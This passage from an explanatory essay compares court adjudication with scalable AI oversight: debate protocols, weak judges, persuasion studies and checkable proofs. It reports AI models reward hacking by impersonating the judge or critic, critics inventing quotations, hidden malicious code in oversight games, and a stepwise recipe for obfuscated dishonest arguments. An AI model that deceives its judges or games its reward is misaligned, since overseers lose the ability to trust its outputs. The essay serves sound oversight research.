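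The 51.7 percent predicted for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right 50 percent of the time. Random play in Mafia almost never catches the enemy, so 13.5 percent could reflect more real skill at oversight, even though Debate looks much safer in these figures. The gap in Debate is also between the parties and the adjudicator, while in Mafia it is between opposing players, with no neutral adjudicator.

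The researchers calculated these success rates rather than observing them. They ran single rounds of oversight, fitted lines to the ratings, and worked out what a chain of overseers would achieve if the lines continued. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points. The calculation also assumes that no model reaches a plateau, although the theory includes plateaus. To decide whether each fitted line should include one, the researchers used a statistical rule that weighs a closer fit against the extra complexity. That rule can detect a plateau only if the tested models have reached it, so one could still start just above the strongest of them.

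The models Engels and colleagues tested are also old. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and their highest-rated model was a version of GPT-4o. Applying the lines to current systems therefore means extending them to more capable models as well as to wider gaps. The opponents were told to deceive, which may differ from deceiving to pursue their own goals. In the code game, stronger models succeeded more often because more of their malicious programs worked, and those programs were no harder to detect. They could become harder to detect once nearly every program works and further gains have to come from hiding the malicious part better.

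This kind of experiment still has two advantages over the court data. In the debate and code games, the researchers know the right answer, so they can measure whether oversight led to a correct decision as well as who won. They could also test gaps of 400 points or more by pairing the weakest of the original 14 models with the much stronger ones that now exist. If they published the predictions of the 2025 lines before running these games, they would learn whether the lines hold at least that far.

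## Does the judge's limited understanding cap a stronger advocate's advantage?

A judge's limited understanding caps a stronger advocate's advantage only if the judge gives little weight to arguments too hard to follow. If the judge takes them on trust, the advantage can grow. Experiments have found both reactions, but people seem to trust what they cannot check more than they should.

Suppose that in the regulator's hearing described earlier, the AI system's safety analysis is 400 pages long and the hearing officer can follow only 50 of them. On one view, the other 350 pages cannot affect the decision, because people must understand an argument before it can persuade them. A more capable system could improve those pages without becoming any more persuasive. On the opposite view, the officer cannot find the errors in those pages and has to judge them by something else, such as how thorough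 they look. A more capable system could then hide more false claims there.

### What a skeptical judge can learn from an interested party

Economists have studied when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision. In the basic models, a party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) gives the example of a seller who can prove that a product meets one standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails.

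Suppose that products have a quality from 1 to 10, and that the buyer always assumes the worst that fits what the seller has proved. A seller whose product is a 10 will prove it. A seller with a 9 will prove that too, to avoid being taken for an 8, and so on down to 2. A seller who proves nothing must have a 1. The buyer therefore learns the quality of every product from a self-interested seller, without needing an opponent to contradict the seller's claims.

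Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that this result requires a decision-maker who thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what the party wants. If the decision-maker falls short, adding a competing party is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and skepticism. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's simpler description of the condition, some party must want the decision-maker to know the truth, whatever it is.

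A lawsuit usually meets that condition, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other. But a party facing a much more capable adversary may never discover the facts that would help it.

These models do not require the judge to be as intelligent as the advocate. The hearing officer could safely deal with a very capable system if the officer knew what a complete safety analysis has to cover and could verify each statement in it. The danger is problems the officer has never heard of, because nobody can suspect that a test is missing without knowing that the test exists.

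People are also less skeptical than the buyer in the example. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people in an experiment disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, and that many recipients were not suspicious enough without repeated feedback. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, found that almost nobody fully corrected for selective evidence, even in a task where anyone who understood that it was selective could easily do so. Judges may do better with practice, but they seldom find out which side was telling the truth.

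### How a naive jury can still get it right

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a much weaker adjudicator in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*. Their jury favors one side before the trial begins and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each side has selected what helps it. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

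Botelho explains the model with a coin. The defendant's true liability is *p*, the coin's chance of landing heads. Each side pays for its own flips, and the plaintiff reports only heads while the defendant reports only tails. In a simplified version, where flips always produce exactly the average result, the plaintiff makes *x* flips and reports *px* heads, and the defendant makes *y* flips and reports (1 − *p*)*y* tails. The jury's bias works as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, so its estimate of *p* is

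(*a* + *px*) / (*a* + *b* + *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*).

Each side keeps flipping until another flip would cost more than it is worth. If a flip costs both sides the same, the estimate is exactly *p*, whatever the jury's bias.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the jury leans toward the plaintiff as if it had already seen six heads and two tails. If the amount at stake is 160 times the cost of a flip, the plaintiff will report 14 heads and the defendant 18 tails. The jury adds these to the six heads and two tails it started with and counts 20 of each. The bias disappears because the defendant's evidence moves this jury more than the plaintiff's does, so the defendant has more reason to look for it.

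The result depends on the two sides having equal costs. If the costs differ, the same calculation multiplies a side's true odds by the ratio of its opponent's cost to its own. A plaintiff with a true *p* of 25 percent who produces evidence at a tenth of the defendant's cost would leave the jury with an estimate of 77 percent. As the plaintiff's costs fall further, the estimate approaches 100 percent. The jury understands every piece of evidence but is still badly misled because it never asks how many flips each side made.

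The kind of bias matters too. Botelho describes a reply by Farmer and Pecorino (2000), who assumed that the jury's bias multiplies the weight of one side's evidence instead of adding a fixed amount to it. More evidence does not cancel this kind of bias, and the contest can make it worse. A judge would be biased in this way if an AI system's reputation led the judge to give extra credit to everything the system presented.

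### When the judge cannot tell which explanation is better

Often both sides have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) gives the example of a merger trial in which opposing economists build models to predict prices. The tribunal has to decide which model is more credible, although it could not have built either.

If the court could rank explanations perfectly, both sides would offer the best-supported one, because any exaggeration would lose to a more accurate rival. Froeb and colleagues then let the court make random errors. Suppose the evidence supports one explanation four times as strongly as the other. In their formula, a court that weighs the evidence correctly, but chooses each explanation with probability proportional to its support, picks the better one 80 percent of the time. If the court is half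 as sensitive to the difference, that falls to 67 percent, and if it cannot tell the explanations apart, to 50 percent. A better argument is worth less as the judge's understanding declines, which is consistent with the case for a cap.

But the decisions get worse. When a party loses little credibility by exaggerating, both sides exaggerate, and Froeb and colleagues find that the resulting bias favors the side with the less likely and more extreme explanation. The bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the amount of evidence grows.

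The cap also depends on the court's errors being random. If a stronger advocate could learn which mistakes a particular judge tends to make, it could exploit the judge's limited understanding by building its explanation around those mistakes.

A court could instead appoint its own expert. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared evidence from the parties with that from an idealized neutral investigator. It found that neither is always better, because the parties know more but the investigator has no side to favor. If an AI system is far more capable than any human expert, the court's expert may not understand its arguments either.

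### How people treat what they cannot follow

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested whether people become suspicious when somebody makes information needlessly hard to understand. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

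Senders tended to report high numbers simply and low ones as long sums, so a suspicious receiver would have taken a long sum as a sign of a low number. But receivers who saw long sums still guessed too high, even after learning the true number in each of many rounds. Jin and colleagues found that about 13 percent underestimated how often a long sum meant a low number, about 34 percent overestimated their own skill at arithmetic, and both mistakes were associated with guesses that were too high.

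This is evidence against a natural cap, because receivers formed a rough impression of what they could not work out and trusted it too much, rather than ignoring the information. Adding up 20 numbers is very different from evaluating a safety analysis, but overconfidence could easily be worse when the reader has no obvious way to discover a mistake.

Courts face a similar problem with expert witnesses, who testify on subjects that judges and jurors do not know well. The usual safeguards are cross-examination and an expert for the other side. The psychologist Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, reports that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed research. An opposing expert who explains the flaws seems to make jurors more doubtful of expert evidence in general, without helping them tell good research from bad. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective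 means to educate jurors* reports that the quality of the science did not affect judges' decisions about whether to admit it, and that scientifically informed cross-examination did not help 192 mock jurors evaluate a psychological test.

General doubt limits what a brilliant expert can achieve, but it also limits an honest expert who is right. If an AI system correctly warned that a design was dangerous, a doubtful judge might discount the warning as soon as the other side produced an expert to dispute it.

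Opposing experts can change how people view a specific piece of evidence. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock trial in which a prosecution expert relied on a fingerprint. A defense expert then gave one of three rebuttals: that fingerprint comparison can go wrong, that this print was unsuitable for comparison, or that the defendant was not its source. All three changed people's view of the fingerprint evidence, and the last two, which offered new evidence, worked best. But people who cannot compare fingerprints themselves might be just as receptive to a mistaken rebuttal.

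*Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) offers only limited support for a cap, because it compared two fairly knowledgeable versions of an expert. In the experiment, 136 students watched a five-minute video of the expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. Students who saw the more knowledgeable version were no more likely to agree, and they found the expert less likeable. They rated that version's knowledge at about 40 out of 50, compared with about 36 for the other.

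Presentation also influences people who judge debates between AI systems. In an experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), it moved their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The largest test of whether listeners limit a better persuader's advantage comes from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. They were not told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings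 with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. The "selected laypeople" had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 contestants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

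| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more factual claims, but their results improved by only 1.0 point (95 percent interval, -0.5 to 2.5).

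The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9. From the human results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that listeners were close to their limit. Selected laypeople moved listeners 2.5 points more than random laypeople did, and elite debaters added another 1.1. If these were equal steps in skill, which is a big assumption, the effect would level off at about 9 points. The AI results show that this flattening came from something about human persuaders, and that listeners could be moved further.

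The same explanation could apply to the court evidence if extra skill seems to stop helping lawyers. If the best lawyers win only slightly more often than good ones, judges may be impossible to persuade any further, or the lawyers may all share some human limit that an AI system would not have.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the limit here was how much information a person can type in a conversation. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how much attitudes changed. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

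Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. These are correlations and do not prove that adding false claims would have worked, but they fit the view that people who cannot check a claim tend to accept it.

AI's lead over the human persuaders was modestly larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). If a lack of understanding capped the better persuader's advantage, the lead should have been smaller among the less informed. But most adults could follow these ordinary policy arguments, so the comparison is weak evidence about arguments that no one can understand.

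The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the attitude change had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading would not help someone who loses a case on the day of the hearing. It might help a regulator that could wait several months before deciding, although the effect of sound arguments would presumably fade as well.

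Unlike in a trial, nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so no opponent could point out a false claim. Participants moved a slider instead of choosing a winner, and a 13-point shift on a scale doesn't correspond to any particular increase in the chance of winning a case. They were also paid members of the public with no duty to get the answer right, whereas a judge has legal training, can demand evidence and may have weeks to think. These differences all probably make AI's advantage smaller in court, but the tested systems date from 2026 or earlier, and the strongest systems now are considerably more capable.

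### Limits on length and time

Slowing the AI down was the only change that removed its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues held one group of AI persuaders to human pace, with replies that averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. These persuaders made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and they did about as well as the coached debaters. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in the debaters' favor to 1.6 in the AI's.

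Courts already limit how much each side can say. US federal appeals courts normally limit each side's main brief to 13,000 words, and the Supreme Court usually gives each side half an hour to speak. Such limits should reduce the advantage of an advocate that can produce unlimited text. A human lawyer with weeks to write can also fill 13,000 words, so the ability to produce more text should matter less in a written appeal than in a live chat.

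A length limit does not ensure that both sides use the space equally well. The restricted AI showed no advantage per word, but it was only told to write briefly, and a more capable system might choose much better sentences. *Automating oral argument*, an essay by the Supreme Court advocate Unikowsky, describes another advantage that a time limit would not remove. A lawyer has two or three seconds to start answering a justice, and an AI system can work out far more in that time. Unikowsky gave an AI model the briefs from a case he had argued and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He thought the answers were excellent, and that some made clever arguments he had missed. The test covers only one case, Unikowsky graded it himself, and the justices had asked their questions in response to his answers, not the AI's.

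Court limits also apply to each document or hearing, so they do little to restrain a party that files more motions, attaches thousands of pages of exhibits or brings more lawsuits. Shah and Levy's court records suggest that activity per case is already rising. A safeguard based on length limits would need to cap the total material that the adjudicator and the opponent have to read.

Reading time also limits how many claims a listener can take in. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Tripling the number of claims at the same density would require about 5,400 words, which few people could read in that time while also writing replies. The listener's capacity would then cap the advantage from making more claims, though not from choosing better arguments.

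Short limits also have a drawback, because a misleading claim can take one sentence to make and several pages to refute. If both sides get the same number of words, the side with the simpler story may benefit, whether or not it is true.

### Claims that a simple checker can verify

For some claims, the advocate's skill at persuasion makes no difference. Computer scientists study such claims through interactive proofs, in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a "verifier" with limited computing power that a statement is true. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of true statements. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with some small probability *ε*:

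for every false statement and every possible prover, Pr(the verifier accepts) ≤ *ε*.

The words "every possible prover" include provers with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

In a standard illustration, Ben tells Ana, who cannot distinguish red from green, that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. Ana puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben can always tell whether she swapped them if the colors differ, but he can only guess if they are the same. After 20 rounds, a liar has less than a one in a million chance of guessing correctly every time. If Ben makes no mistakes, Ana can be confident that the colors differ even though she cannot see the difference, no matter how eloquent Ben is.

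Machine-checked proofs offer similar protection in mathematics. The author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program checks that it follows from the rules. In 2005, the mathematician Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring regions match. The original 1976 proof had depended on computer calculations too long for people to check by hand. If the enormous proof that Irving and colleagues imagined were in this form, the checker would accept or reject the lemma on page 1,729 without any need for debate, and the proof would be equally safe to rely on however skilled a liar its author was.

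Skill matters again wherever the real situation departs from the idealized one. Ben could win by catching a reflection of Ana's hands, and a very capable system might find a bug in the checker. A small checker makes such a bug harder to find, because people can examine a short program much more thoroughly than a long proof.

A formal statement may also not mean what people think it means. Suppose a developer proves that a program always outputs a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The proof is correct, but the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same names as the input. A judge still has to understand what was proved, even if the proof is far too long to follow.

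A simple program could check parts of many legal disputes. In an eviction case, it could confirm that the landlord had added up the unpaid rent correctly or had waited the required number of days before filing. It could also have shown Hector that his response had not gone to the court. But it could not decide whether an apartment was fit to live in or whether a witness was honest. Even the rent calculation depends on someone having recorded the payments accurately.

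The same is true of AI safety. A developer might prove that a program never uses memory it should not, or never tells a machine to move faster than a set limit. It is much harder to state formally that a system will not deceive its users or help someone cause a disaster, because deception and disasters depend on people and the outside world. Any proof would have to assume a mathematical description of that world, and the parties could dispute its accuracy.

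The share of claims that can be checked also matters less than whether the decision depends on any that cannot. If a safety case needs ten claims to be true and a checker verifies nine, a dishonest system can lie about the tenth. Checking the nine would still help, because the opponent and the judge could spend all their time on the tenth. A regulator could go further and refuse to rely on any important claim without a checkable proof. That would protect it from being talked into a false claim, but it would have to reject many systems that are safe in ways nobody can yet prove.

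## Does an equally capable opponent remove the advantage?

An equally capable opponent removes one party's advantage over the other, but both remain much more capable than the judge. The judge will reach the right answer only if the opponent can find the flaw in a false argument and explain it so that the judge understands. In experiments from 2026, a second AI system often helped weaker judges in this way, but not when the judges failed to check its claims.

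The idea of an equally capable opponent comes from research on legal representation. If a tenant loses because only the landlord has a lawyer, the obvious remedy is to give the tenant one too. In the regulator's hearing, where the developer's AI system has written a 400-page safety analysis, the equivalent is to give the agency a second AI to search the analysis for errors.

In the earlier formula combining merits and effort, the arguments of two equally capable sides cancel out, however capable both are, and only the merits affect the outcome. If the merits favor one side by 9 to 1 and *β*, the weight on the merits, is 1, that side wins 90 percent of the time. But adding a second advocate does not automatically raise *β*. If the dispute is so technical that *β* falls to one half, the same side wins only 75 percent of the time, and if the judge cannot respond to the merits at all, it wins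 half the time. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of Chinese courts, judges made fewer errors with two powerful lawyers than with two ordinary ones, but those judges understood any evidence the lawyers presented.

### Why a truthful debater should win

An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise or bad inference, so an opponent can defeat it by refuting a single step, while the liar has to defend them all. Irving and colleagues built AI debate around this asymmetry. In competitive debating, a team loses credit if it leaves any of the other side's points unanswered, but in AI debate, showing that one point is wrong is enough. An equally capable opponent should also be able to think of any trick the liar could.

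Their PSPACE theorem assumes much more than equal ability, though. It assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. The example of counting primes shows why the computing power matters. When Alice gives a false total, Bob has to say which half of the range she has miscounted. For a large enough range, no real computer could count the primes in either half. Bob would have to guess, and if he picked the half that Alice had counted correctly, she would win.

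Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a similar result when people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an "obfuscated argument", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factor below some value *X* and none above *X* either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but saying which would mean making progress toward factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, the honest one has to guess again each time. After 20 divisions, the chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a million.

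They do not think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to expose. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe for making them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
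3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and keep going.

Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. In both honest and dishonest arguments, one side says every step is probably right, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is fine.

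The length comes from the gap in understanding between the debaters and the judge. An expert may know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and has to replace them with many small steps the layperson can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI: a calculation that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long to write out in a form a person can check. Making both debaters more capable could therefore make the problem worse by widening the gap between them and the judge.

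An argument with many independent supports is safer because random checks are more likely to find an error if it is false. If a million-step argument contains one fatal error, checking 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. If the argument can fail only when at least 5 percent of its steps are wrong, 100 random checks will find an error in a false argument more than 99 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short enough nor robust enough for random checks to be reliable.

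### Letting the opponent estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to locate the error. A "prover" gives an answer and breaks its reasons into a few smaller claims. Its opponent, the "estimator", states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks one claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the last claim.

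In the final round, Alice receives

*a* × (*H* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's estimate and *H* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The value of *a* is 1 if Alice said the estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. In earlier rounds, she earns smaller amounts by showing that Bob's estimates are inconsistent with each other. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

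Suppose Alice makes four claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. If Alice says that one of his figures is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can still say that her argument as a whole is certainly wrong, because four claims can each be 75 percent likely when exactly one is false. He no longer loses for failing to find an error that Alice cannot find either.

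Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit what a dishonest Alice gains without using much more computing power than she does. This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, which holds against every possible prover, because it holds only on average and only against a prover whose computing power Bob can roughly match. Three of the authors found and corrected a faulty definition in an early version of the theorem.

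But this also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the steps add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each step's probability of being wrong is at most *ε*, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*.

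Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. Now suppose a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be true, and one false step is hidden at random among them. Each step has only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so *ρ* is 1,000 for the argument as a whole.

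Bob's task quickly gets harder as more fragile arguments are allowed. An honest Alice's guaranteed average gain is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds, that is about 0.0002, and Bob has to estimate very precisely to keep a dishonest Alice from gaining as much. The limit on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims Alice offers at once, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

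A regulator using this method would reject some safe systems because the arguments for their safety are too fragile to withstand Bob's doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this mistake to accepting a false argument. Their comparison with legal arguments, which they describe as combining many uncertain pieces of evidence, may be too optimistic, because a single defect can defeat a legal claim. For example, a landlord who has proved the lease, the missed payments and the eviction notice can still lose if the notice went out a day early.

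### Experiments with human judges

The first debate experiments mostly gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, a program tried to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing AI players chose the pixels. In later experiments, debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and debate often helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that debate was much less reliable when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

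Carro and colleagues studied the harder situation, in which the debaters' advantage was ability. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

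Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one of the two statements and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy there fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is partly due to the low starting point. Tossing a coin would have raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to about 50 percent. The percentages imply that this group had roughly 90 judges, too few for 57.6 percent to be clearly better than guessing. But accuracy also rose in two other groups after they read a debate and before they discussed it, from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other. Accuracy after the debate was about 59 percent across all three groups, which would be very unlikely if the judges were guessing. Debate probably helps people, but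 these judges still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

Adding judges helped only under some conditions. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate, as a jury would, left their accuracy at about 62 percent.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

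Carro and colleagues also had weaker AI models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 percent without the debate to about 90 percent with it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, although that fall could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the experiment, a stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the paper's version of consultancy, the first model argued for its answer and there was no critic. The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones.

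| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

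The gain for the first pair was 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges less willing to accept wrong answers. In coding tasks, for example, a critic could name an input that made the program fail, and the judge could check that input.

The gap in problem-solving ability between the two models does not explain the pattern, since it was larger in the last pair than in the first. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, where judges verified answers much less often once a critic had spoken and tended to summarize its opinion instead. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and the data cannot show which condition matters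 more.

A much more capable critic would easily meet the first condition, but its capability might make the second harder to meet. A judge is less likely to check the critic's claims when the judge trusts the critic more or understands less.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But in theory, most of debate's power comes from many rounds that narrow a dispute to one small step. A judge may not need those rounds if they can test a program on one input, but probably would if they faced an argument thousands of pages long.

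### Training the two sides against each other

The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates, so they may not have learned how to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model is trained to win. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers and was not trained during the experiment. In one version, the model tried to persuade the judge that its answer was correct. In another, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the answer.

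Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge remained much more reliable and the model's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small gain at the peak, because people who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

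This success depended on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote much longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long responses. The same model played both roles, so the critic's advantage came from its position rather than from greater ability. As Galanter argued about litigants, equal skill does not make a contest equal if the procedure favors one side.

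When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the answer and claimed errors that did not exist. Letting the other side reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. But the rebuttals were no more admirable than the critic's arguments, using capital letters and accusing the critic. Equal opponents can compete by misleading the judge as well as by exposing each other's errors, and which works better depends on the judge's weaknesses.

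Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to lead the judge to the correct verdict, with rewards based on the right answers. It learned slowly, although another version quickly became good at recognizing wrong answers itself. Knowing the right answer and getting a weaker judge to accept it are evidently different skills. All of these judges were also closer in ability to the debaters than in the cases where Engels and colleagues predicted that debate would barely beat guessing.

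### Will both sides have equally good AI?

Researchers can give both sides in an experiment the same model, but in practice each side uses whatever it can afford and is allowed to use. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* argues that lawyers at the US Supreme Court are moving ahead of the justices in using AI. Private firms have more freedom and money to experiment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has said that she does not use generative AI "because it would be insecure".

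The lawyers also have more data on the justices than the justices have on them, because a justice may have heard 70 cases a term for decades, while most advocates have argued fewer than 20. Neal Katyal, who has argued 54 cases at the Court, said that he prepared for a case about tariffs with an AI system trained on every question the justices had asked in 25 years. He credited it with predicting an argument that won over the Chief Justice. A TaxProf Blog post suggests that he may have overstated the system's role, and a single win cannot show how much it helped.

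If both parties hire lawyers who use such a system, the parties are equally capable, but the gap between them and the court widens. The system also learns about the particular judges who will decide the case, which makes their errors easier to predict and exploit. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training against one unchanging judge had much the same effect.

In ordinary courts, the rules may keep AI from the people who need it most, while a company suing over a debt can have its lawyers use any AI they like. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain that in US states only lawyers may apply the law to a person's situation, and that it is unclear whether an AI tool would break this rule. More than 70 percent of people sued over debts lose because they never respond. New York has a form that lets them respond by ticking boxes, but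 one of the boxes asks about "laches", a defense based on the other side's delay. When a nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, it had to go to court to argue that this was legal. It won protection at first, but lost it when the state appealed.

A regulator might not have access to an equally capable system, because a developer could prepare its case with one it had not yet released, perhaps the one under review. An agency that could only buy released models would start at a disadvantage. It could require the developer to supply the same system to the other side, but if that system were the one under review, the other side would be relying on a copy of it to find reasons to reject it.

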